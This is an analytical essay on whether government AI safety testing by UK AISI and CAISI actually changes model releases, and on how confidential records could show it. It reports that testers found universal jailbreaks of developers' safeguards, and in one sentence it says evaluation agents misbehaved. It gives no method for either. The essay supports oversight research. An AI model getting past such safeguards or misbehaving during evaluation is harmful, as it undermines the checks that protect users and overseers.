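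If the argument is right, the restrictions were shorter than they would have been without CAISI, because officials had their own people to ask. The best-supported effect of testing in these two cases may therefore be that the public got the models sooner, although ministers usually describe testing as a way to make models safer before release.

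## Telling quiet influence from influence that is claimed but absent

The American interventions of June 2026 were unusual in being public. More often, government testers examine a model, officials say little, and the developer launches it on the planned date. Such a launch has at least four plausible explanations, which differ on whether the testing achieved anything.

### Four explanations for a launch on schedule

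- Private repair: the testers reported weaknesses, and the developer fixed them before launch without telling the public.
- Preparation: the developer strengthened its safeguards before the test because it knew the test was coming, which left the testers little to find.
- Reassurance: the test found nothing new, but it made the developer or the government more confident about the launch.
- Ceremony: the developer was never going to act on the results, and both sides later took credit for a safer model.

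Preparation counts as counterfactual influence if the developer would not have done the same work without the test. Private repair counts only if nobody else would have found the flaws in time. Reassurance may change the launch date but not the model, and ceremony changes nothing. One launch can involve several of these. For example, a developer might prepare for the biology tests, repair a flaw in its cyber safeguards and ignore a third finding. It is therefore best to assess influence one safeguard at a time.

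| Evidence | Private repair | Preparation | Reassurance | Ceremony | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Both sides praise the collaboration, and a specific repair may come out | Both sides praise the collaboration | Both sides praise the collaboration | Both sides praise the collaboration | No, unless someone describes a specific repair |
| Leaks | Few, because routine repairs rarely leak | Few, perhaps about a rush before the test | Almost none | Few, perhaps from testers whose findings nobody used | Slightly |
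| Dates | Launch on time, safeguards change after the report | Launch on time, safeguards change before the test | Launch on time or early, no safeguard change linked to the test | Launch on time, no safeguard change linked to the test | Not for the launch date. Yes for the safeguard dates, which are mostly secret |
| Repeat access | Continues, even at some cost | Continues | Continues, even at some cost | Continues while it is cheap | Only when access becomes costly |
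| Differences between developers | Those with weak in-house testing change most after a test | Those expecting a test start it with stronger safeguards | Tested and untested models have similar safeguards | Tested and untested models have similar safeguards | Yes, except between reassurance and ceremony |

Outsiders can most easily see statements, launch dates and repeat access, which would look mostly the same whether testing had a quiet influence or was only claimed to have one. It would be more useful to know when safeguards changed and to compare developers, but outsiders rarely have the data.

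Reassurance and ceremony are especially hard to tell apart because they differ in what the developer would have done after a bad result, which a clean test doesn't show. Only launches where the testers found something serious can help distinguish them. For example, UK AISI's testing of GPT-5.6 was not purely ceremonial, because OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks the institute reported.

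Repeated access to companies' most valuable products is weaker evidence of the testing's influence than it looks, because a company might grant it if the test takes little effort and pleases a government. A company's response when access becomes inconvenient is more informative. That happened in September 2026, when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, as Jones reported. The episode is only weak evidence that Anthropic regarded the test as a formality. A company with that view would have withheld the model, but the White House had reportedly asked to test new models first, and a company that valued the British findings highly might still have complied.

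### When the likelihood ratio is one

Suppose both sides would say the same things whether or not the testing had influence, and outsiders cannot see the records. Each statement is then equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of one), so no number of them should change a reader's estimate of the probability that the testing had influence. Two readers who began at 20% and 80% could follow the subject for years without getting closer to agreement, and neither would have made a mistake.

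The same reasoning applies to a policy of never commenting. A government that follows the policy without exception will be silent whether the test changed the model greatly or not at all, so its refusal to discuss a particular model is not evidence either way.

British ministers do make exceptions, so their silence can be evidence about whether testing had any influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister would mention a real success 40% of the time and would claim a success that never happened 10% of the time. The probability of silence is then 60% if there was influence and 90% if there was none, so an outsider who thought influence was 50% likely should lower that to 40% after hearing nothing. To prevent outsiders from drawing such conclusions, a government would have to keep quiet about its successes too.

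The timing of the policy also matters, because a government that adopts it before testing anything cannot have chosen it because of the results. CAISI had already published some findings when officials reportedly told it to stop in June 2026, so the results could have influenced that decision. Officials might have wanted to spare American developers embarrassment, or to hide how little the centre had achieved, or neither. Without knowing the reason, an outsider can't tell whether the order makes it more or less likely that the testing changed releases.

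The companies' September 2025 posts describe repairs that followed government findings, so readers have some reason to think an undocumented launch also involved repairs. But the companies chose which cases to publish, and repairs were probably less common in the unpublished ones.

### Changes made before the test

The anticipation effect is the hardest kind of influence to detect. If a developer strengthens a safeguard because a test is coming, there may be no finding, report or repair to discover later.

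Political scientists have studied the same problem in governments since the 1930s. Carl Friedrich described the rule of anticipated reactions, now usually called the law of anticipated reactions. People who are subject to someone's influence try to foresee how that person will react, and they adjust before that person acts. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British diplomat, who said in private that public opinion had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich answered that officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their next move. Because they usually guessed right, they rarely had to reverse a policy. Friedrich later gave the rule its own chapter in *Man and His Government*.

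Friedrich also suggested how to detect this influence. He argued that a person or group that has visibly forced the reversal of one decision probably influences many others in the same setting. By this rule, the withdrawal of Fable 5 matters well beyond one model, because every American developer learned what officials could do. But officials used export controls to force that withdrawal. It is therefore a reason to think that developers now anticipate the reactions of the White House and the Commerce Department, but a much weaker reason to think that they anticipate what a testing laboratory will find.

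The nearest equivalent for the testers is Anthropic's decision to restructure its safeguards after government testers reported a universal jailbreak. It would be natural for engineers who had been through that to ask what the testers would try next. We can't use the rule to estimate how often they did, or how much they changed as a result.

In 1982, Weingast and Moran proposed a better test in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law. Critics said Congress had lost control of such agencies, because it seldom held hearings about them and gave little attention to their budgets. Weingast and Moran pointed out that an obedient agency would also need few hearings, so rare hearings were consistent with either tight control or none. A tested model that launches on time presents much the same difficulty.

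They therefore looked for a prediction on which the two theories disagreed. If the senators who oversaw the FTC controlled it, its choice of cases should change when their views changed. They measured those views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. From 1964 to 1976, when the Senate subcommittee's ratings were higher, a larger share of the FTC's cases fell under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a recent consumer law, and a smaller share fell under older laws, such as those on fur, wool and textile labels. They concluded that Congress had substantial influence without holding regular hearings.

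According to a published summary of his criticism, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that theories of this kind assume control and then illustrate how it might work, without showing that anyone should expect it. The statistics could also reflect a common cause, since a popular consumer movement could have changed both the senators and the FTC at the same time. The sharpest change in the subcommittee came after the period the statistics cover. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, but the FTC did not follow promptly and ended up in a public fight with Congress. Weingast and Moran attributed this to the many cases the FTC already had under way. Their explanation is reasonable, but it shows how easily someone who believes in hidden influence can explain a failed prediction.

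Their method is still the right one to copy. A government institute sometimes changes what it tests. If developers anticipate its tests, their preparation should then change too.

### Power, luck and good guessing

A tester can also appear powerful because it wants what the developer was going to do anyway. In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined a senator who always correctly guesses which side will win a vote and joins it. If power were measured by how often the Senate voted the senator's way, this senator would rank at the top, even though the Senate influences the senator. An institute that mostly recommended fixes its partners had already planned would appear just as influential.

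*Power and luck* explains that the political theorist Brian Barry used "luck" for the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" for how much trying increases that probability. Suppose a developer would repair a certain kind of weakness before launch 80% of the time without a government test and 90% of the time with one. The institute running the test would get the repair it wanted 90% of the time, but its luck would be 80% and its decisiveness only 10 percentage points.

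Barry judged an actor's power by how much opposition it could overcome. By that standard, a repair that the developer had good reason to resist, because it would block paying customers or delay a launch, is stronger evidence of influence than an easy patch. Most of the repairs that developers have described were easy patches.

Another way to measure unseen influence is to ask the people it affects. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, surveyed executives in federal agencies to compare the influence of Congress and the president. In a similar confidential survey, researchers could ask developers' safety staff what they did before a government test and whether they would have done it without the test. The second answer would be an opinion, but safety staff are the people best placed to give it. The survey would have to reach engineers, because a company's policy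 staff would probably repeat its public statements.

### How strong the anticipation effect should be

A developer has a reason to prepare for a test only if it expects to lose more by waiting to see whether testers find a flaw than by fixing the flaw early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early fix takes ten days of engineering work. Government testers have a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and fixing it then would take 12 days. The expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 12, or six days, so the developer waits. If a discovery would also lead officials to take the model offline, a further loss equivalent to 60 days of work, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.5 × (12 + 60), or 36 days, and the developer fixes the flaw early.

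UK AISI keeps its findings confidential and cannot stop a launch. This makes the institute easy to cooperate with, but it also means that a company that does badly in its tests faces little embarrassment and no formal delay. Companies therefore have less reason to prepare for the tests, which makes it harder to argue that the British system works mainly through anticipation. The remaining reasons to prepare are to avoid a rushed repair just before launch and to stay on good terms with the government. Most developers would also have reason to fix flaws even if UK AISI did not exist, because attackers or private testers might find them.

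Since June 2026 the incentive has probably been stronger in the United States, where developers have seen the government withdraw a model. But they may not know what to prepare for. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the executive order gives no public definition of a "covered frontier model", and the benchmarks are classified. Officials may explain the standard to developers in private. If they don't, a cautious company might strengthen everything, while another might decide that guessing is pointless.

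### What would count against it

An obvious objection is that nobody can refute the anticipation effect. If testers find flaws, the testing worked, and if they find none, the developer must have prepared. A believer can avoid this trap by naming in advance the results that would count against the effect:

- Testers get past the first version of each new model as easily as they got past the last one.
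- Safeguards improve just as much in subjects that the institute does not test.
- A developer does the same preparation when it learns that a test will not take place.
- Developers that expect no government test hand their private testers equally strong safeguards.

There is some public evidence on whether developers strengthen safeguards because they expect a test. UK AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and often took only hours with GPT-5.6 too. OpenAI knew from GPT-5.5 that the institute would look for such jailbreaks and how quickly it could find them, so a strong anticipation effect should have made GPT-5.6 noticeably harder to jailbreak. This counts against a strong effect on those safeguards. A weak one remains possible, because the institute might have needed only minutes if OpenAI had not expected a test.

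An interruption in UK testing offers a chance to check the third, the anticipation effect. The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents misbehaved in July. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most of its evaluation work could resume. For about two months, developers had less reason to expect the highest-risk cyber evaluations. If the effect is large, they should have put less work into their cyber safeguards for launches in that period than for launches before or after it.

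The comparison would be imperfect even with complete internal records. Developers knew the pause was temporary, and two months is short compared with the time it takes to prepare a model. Anthropic and OpenAI were also dealing with their own hacking incidents that summer, which gave them other reasons to work on cyber safeguards. A drop in effort during the pause would therefore be fairly good evidence for the effect, because it would have come despite those pressures, while steady effort would be weaker evidence against it.

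Someone who believes the testing has quiet influence may have a good answer to any one of these results. If they have an answer to all of them, they should say what else would change their mind, because otherwise their claim makes no predictions.

### Who gains from saying that testing works

The institute, the minister and the developer usually all benefit when people believe that testing improves models, though each sometimes has a reason to understate its effect.

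The institute needs money, staff and access, and a record of influence helps it get all three. But boasting that it had forced changes could annoy the companies that supply the models, and could expose the institute to blame if a model it had supposedly made safe later caused harm. An institute that wants legal powers also has a reason to understate its influence, since it can hardly argue that it needs them if companies already follow its suggestions. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

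A minister resisting a new law gains from saying that the voluntary system already works, as Narayan did in the spring written answers. But on 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage risks effectively (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A government arguing for new rules has less to gain from saying that its existing tests already improve models, so if a minister says so now, the statement deserves more weight than it would have had in April.

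Burnham also called the institute "a global asset" and credited the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, of the rival Conservative Party, with setting it up. Politicians rarely praise what their opponents create, so the compliment was probably sincere. But Burnham was praising the institute for helping the government. He had just read out its warning that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Such advice can be valuable to a government even if no developer changes a safeguard because of a test.

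Developers gain from overstating the government's influence when they want to look responsible, discourage legislation or share the blame for a later accident. They gain from understating it when they want customers to credit the company's own engineers for the product's safety, or when they fear that one concession will become a permanent requirement. OpenAI expressed that fear in June, when it said that government approval should not become the long-term default. The American government also has a reason to understate its influence, because it has promised not to license AI models.

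When all three parties would gain from the same story, their agreement is weak evidence that the story is true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each would endorse the claim of influence 90% of the time if it was true and 80% of the time if it was false. Even if they decided independently, three endorsements would raise belief in the claim from 50% to only 59%. If they agreed on the wording together, the three endorsements would count as one, and belief should rise to only 53%. The evidence would still be weak with any other realistic numbers if each party would probably have endorsed a false claim as well.

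Outsiders often learn more when the parties disagree publicly. The July dispute over whether GPT-5.6 had needed the administration's permission showed that people close to the process understood the arrangement differently, which a joint announcement would have concealed.

### When nothing visible changes

A model that launches on time, with no announced changes and no leaks, is only weak evidence that testing had no influence, because private repair and preparation would usually look the same from outside. Suppose outsiders would notice a change in 5% of launches where testing had influence, and would wrongly credit testing with a change in 2% of launches where it had none. Seeing no change should then lower belief that testing had influence from 50% to about 49%. A sceptic who treats every quiet launch as a point against the institute overcounts weak evidence, much as a believer does with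 repeated praise.

Testing can also influence a release by reassuring people, which is easy to overlook because people expect influence to mean delays and restrictions. Suppose a developer plans to hold a model back for four more weeks of internal testing, but launches it immediately after a clean government test. The government test has brought the launch forward by four weeks without changing the model or its safeguards. Users benefit if the model was as safe as the test indicated. Officials may also become less worried, as they seem to have after CAISI finished testing GPT-5.6. To distinguish this influence from a test that changed nothing, an outsider would need to know whether anyone had been waiting for the result.

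A clean test result can also make a launch less safe if the developer relies on it too heavily. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that testers would find such a flaw 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a serious flaw is 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or about 4%. If the testers had too little time and would have found only 20% of serious flaws, the chance is about 8%. These figures are also illustrative. In the second case, a developer that cancelled four weeks of its own testing because of the clean result would give up a real check even though the chance of a serious flaw had fallen only from 10% to about 8%.

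## Records that could settle the question without publishing the findings

Quiet launches are hard to interpret because outsiders don't know what the developer had planned before the test or what it did about each finding afterwards. The developer and the testers could record both, and someone trusted to read the records could publish totals without revealing how any safeguard fails. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI publishes such records, but other fields and, more recently, AI companies have tried parts of the idea.

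### Before the test: a sealed plan

Before the testers get the model, the developer would write down its plan for releasing the model if the government never tested it. The plan would include the launch date, the first customers, the version of each safeguard, the flaws the developer already knows about, and whether it intends to fix each one before launch.

No company would want to publish that file, but it can publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, 64 in the case of the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can work out the file from the string or find a second file with the same string.

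Suppose the developer publishes the string on 1 March and keeps the file. In June it gives the file to an auditor, who runs the formula again. If the result matches the published string, the auditor knows that the developer had exactly this file on 1 March.

Short files need extra protection because their contents can be guessed. If the file contained only a launch date, anyone could hash all 365 dates in the year and see which one matched. The developer prevents this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it. The developer can also hash each item separately, which would let it reveal the planned launch date later without revealing the list of flaws.

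If a file matches the hash registered for it, the file existed by the registration date and has not changed since, but it may still be dishonest or incomplete. A developer could also register three plans with different launch dates and later reveal only the convenient one, so a public register should allow only one plan per model, with dated amendments. The developer could also refuse to open the file, so an outside custodian, such as an audit firm, would have to hold a sealed copy.

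If a developer lodges its plan the day before a test, the plan will already reflect any preparations it made because of the test, so comparing the plan with the actual release would miss their effect. To capture that effect, the developer would have to lodge a first plan before it knew whether the government would test the model.

### During and after the test: a log of findings and responses

Once testing starts, the testers and the developer would keep a shared log with one entry per finding. Each entry would record:

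- the date of the report and how serious the testers judged the flaw to be;
- whether the flaw was on the developer's sealed list;
- what the developer did, and when;
- any effect on the launch date or on who got access.

The testers should grade each flaw's severity before they see the developer's response, since both sides may later be tempted to call an unrepaired flaw minor. If the two sides disagree about an entry, the log should include both versions.

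An invented log shows how much the choice of total matters. Suppose that in one year government testers report 40 findings on six models. The developers act on 25 of them and repair the flaw each time. Of those 25 flaws, ten were new to the developer and 15 were already on a sealed list. Two findings each delayed a different launch. All of these statements about the log are true:

| Statement | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
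|---|---|
| Developers fixed 25 vulnerabilities that the government reported | The testing caused 25 repairs |
| Developers left 15 reported vulnerabilities unfixed | They ignored 15 serious dangers |
| Testing delayed two of six launches | The testers often hold models back |
| 95% of findings had no effect on a launch date | The testing hardly matters |

A minister could choose the first statement and a critic the last, and neither would be lying.

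The sealed plans allow a better estimate than any of these. Suppose the developers had scheduled repairs before launch for 12 of the 15 known flaws and had meant to launch with the other three. If they would have kept to those schedules, the testing caused at most 13 of the 25 repairs: the ten new flaws and the three the developers had planned to leave. The true number could be lower, because someone else might have found some of the new flaws before launch. If the log also shows that private testers reported four of the ten in time, the maximum drops to nine.

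The sealed plan gives the original launch date, but launches slip for many reasons, so the developer should record every reason when it moves the date. The published total should also include the length of each delay, because a three-day delay and a five-week delay are very different results.

### Who reads the log

An auditor with security clearance, or a parliamentary committee whose members are allowed to see secret material, could read the logs and publish the totals. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already oversees the spy agencies this way, and marks removed text in its reports with asterisks. It would probably need a wider remit to cover UK AISI's work with private companies.

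Ordinary select committees are in a weaker position. On 27 November 2026 the Commons business committee, which had struggled to get a meeting with UK AISI that summer, asked Anthropic about the redactions in an outside evaluator's report on the company. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify" the evaluator's work.

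The reader also has to check that the repairs are real. UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so an entry should be marked "fixed" only after a retest of the version customers get.

Even totals can reveal confidential information. If only one company launched a model in a given quarter, reporting "one launch delayed" identifies the product. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, warns its own staff that confirming they *don't* have access to something "reveals information by exclusion". An auditor could instead publish annual totals for all companies combined, but readers then couldn't tell a developer that repairs everything from one that repairs nothing.

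### Transport: public tracking without a veto

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes but, much like UK AISI, cannot order anyone to adopt them. It publishes each recommendation and grades the recipient's response, with labels such as "Closed—Acceptable Action" and "Open—Unacceptable Response". By law, the transportation secretary must answer a recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for a refusal.

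The board has long said that recipients adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body that cannot compel them, but it doesn't show how much influence the board had, because some recipients would have made the change anyway. The board uses the label "Closed—Reconsidered" for several purposes, including marking cases where the recipient was already doing what it recommended. That use is roughly equivalent to the "already known" column in the log.

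Publicly tracking safety recommendations doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. After a fatal train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the National Transportation Safety Board called for automatic systems that stop trains before they collide. Congress didn't require them until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. But for decades anyone could see that the railways had not done what the board asked, while outsiders can't see whether an AI developer has done what government testers asked.

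### Banking: confidential findings and published totals

Bank supervision is closer to AI testing because the findings stay secret. US Federal Reserve examiners send banks private orders, called "matters requiring attention", to fix deficiencies. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* describes the Fed's bank ratings as confidential, but the Fed publishes totals of outstanding orders.

The totals have moved for reasons other than the health of the banks. In February 2026 the Fed's staff told banks that examiners would review outstanding orders and drop those that did not fit a new focus on immediate financial risks, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (2026). KPMG (2026) later reported that the number at community and regional banks had fallen to about its pre-2023 level, partly because of the review. American Banker's *Large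 bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* noted that the volume of orders had decreased substantially even without the change in criteria.

The Fed has also changed how it treats flaws that a bank finds itself. If the bank promptly starts to fix a flaw, examiners will now presume that it is an "observation" and not a formal order, according to Starling Insights. This encourages banks to look for problems, but it also rewards a bank that claims to have discovered one just before the examiner records it. A sealed list would make that harder for an AI developer to do. The Fed has also told examiners to rely on a bank's internal audit, if they rate it satisfactory, to confirm repairs, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Changes Supervisory Operating Principles*. An AI auditor who did the same would be relying on the developer to report whether each flaw was fixed, which is the most important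 column in the log.

Does confidential supervision change what banks do? The best evidence I would point a sceptic to is absent from any log.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses the Fed's internal records of how examiners spend their time to compare banks that got different amounts of attention. The largest banks in each Fed district get more of that time than similar banks that happen to be in districts with larger banks. The closely watched banks held safer loans and had less volatile results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

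This design captures the anticipation effect, which a log of findings misses, because it compares the banks' behavior rather than their responses to examiners. The researchers also published the result without disclosing the findings on any bank. A cleared researcher could try something similar with government AI testing, but would have only a handful of developers to compare, while the economists had hundreds of banks.

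Confidential supervision can also fail without the public knowing. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for its peers, according to the Fed's own review. The public learned this only after the collapse. Publishing the number of findings still open would have warned people, whereas publishing the number issued would only have made the supervisors look busy.

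### What the AI companies have started to allow

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators see internal material that UK AISI and CAISI may never have seen. None of the announced projects examines how a company responded to government findings, but their terms show the conditions that a reader of the log might face.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would work in its offices, with access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would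 help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

The first results came three weeks later and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

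Access to private records changed what the public learned. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the same report put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A minister's claim of a "large number of vulnerabilities" could need a similar correction.

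OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The published terms for two of them are fairly detailed.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| What OpenAI can keep out of the report | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
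| What the assessor can say about the gaps | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes the Apollo terms, which also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its full, unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

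Two of these limits would matter a great deal when studying whether testing influences releases. If a developer cancelled a model after a bad government test, the model would remain internal, so an assessor on Transluce's terms could never report the largest effect testing can have. The reason for a delay may also exist only in conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff would probably discuss such a decision. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

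The other weakness is independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) pointed to METR's social ties with AI company staff and argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. The second point is hard to rebut while access is voluntary. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

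In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed a system of outside assessment that would not rely on developers' money. The US Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors under the June executive order. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the companies, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The assessors would check the government's standards for rating models, which would not by itself show what developers did with the results, but the same centres would be well suited to read a log.

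### How the records could go wrong

Publishing totals gives testers and developers a reason to make them look better. Testers could split one jailbreak into several findings, which the auditor can limit by counting underlying causes. Developers could raise their score by making trivial fixes quickly and leaving the hard ones, so the totals should separate serious flaws from minor ones.

A developer could use the sealed list to overstate or understate what the government testers contributed. It could leave known flaws off the list and then claim to have learned of them from the testers, perhaps to flatter the government and head off a law. Or, to take the credit itself, it could write something as vague as "the filter may be vulnerable to jailbreaks" and claim to have known about everything the testers found. An auditor could guard against vague entries by counting only specific descriptions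 as matches. Omissions are harder to find because the auditor would have to search the developer's internal bug reports for earlier mentions of the flaw.

The worst outcome is that developers stop cooperating. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September even though no register existed, and an unflattering annual total would give a company one more reason to do the same. The register should also list models that developers withheld. Otherwise, the totals would improve whenever the most difficult company stopped submitting models.

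### The case against disclosure

Opponents of such records reasonably argue that testing works best when engineers can admit to testers that something is broken, and that a written list of known flaws could help someone sue the company. A company that expects a court to read the list may write a shorter one or avoid looking for flaws. Even a total could help attackers. If they learned that eight serious flaws remained unrepaired, they would know that a search was worthwhile.

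The danger to the public is easier to manage than the legal risk, because an auditor can wait until developers have repaired the flaws. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own principles for assessors already ask for time to fix findings before publication. The legal risk is more serious. Managing it would probably require a law that keeps the sealed lists out of civil lawsuits, and such a law would also protect companies that had been careless.

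There is more evidence than a year ago that developers might accept an outside reader. METR's staff now use Anthropic's internal tools, which is far more intrusive than reading a table of dates and responses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. However, the companies volunteered for that exercise and could approve what METR disclosed. They may be less willing to let a parliamentary committee decide what is disclosed.

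Some critics object that totals reveal too little. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". The objection is strong when the question is how dangerous a model is, because experts disagree about how to measure that. Checking whether a flaw was on a list on 1 March and whether the developer repaired it by 20 March takes much less judgment, so a trusted reader's account of the records is more credible.

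UK AISI could begin without any sealed plans. It already knows how many findings it reported, when it reported them and which flaws were gone when it tested again. It could publish totals from these records once a year, unless its agreements with the companies, which are also confidential, forbid it. The totals would not show which findings were new to the developers, but they would replace "a large number" with a figure that MPs could ask about.
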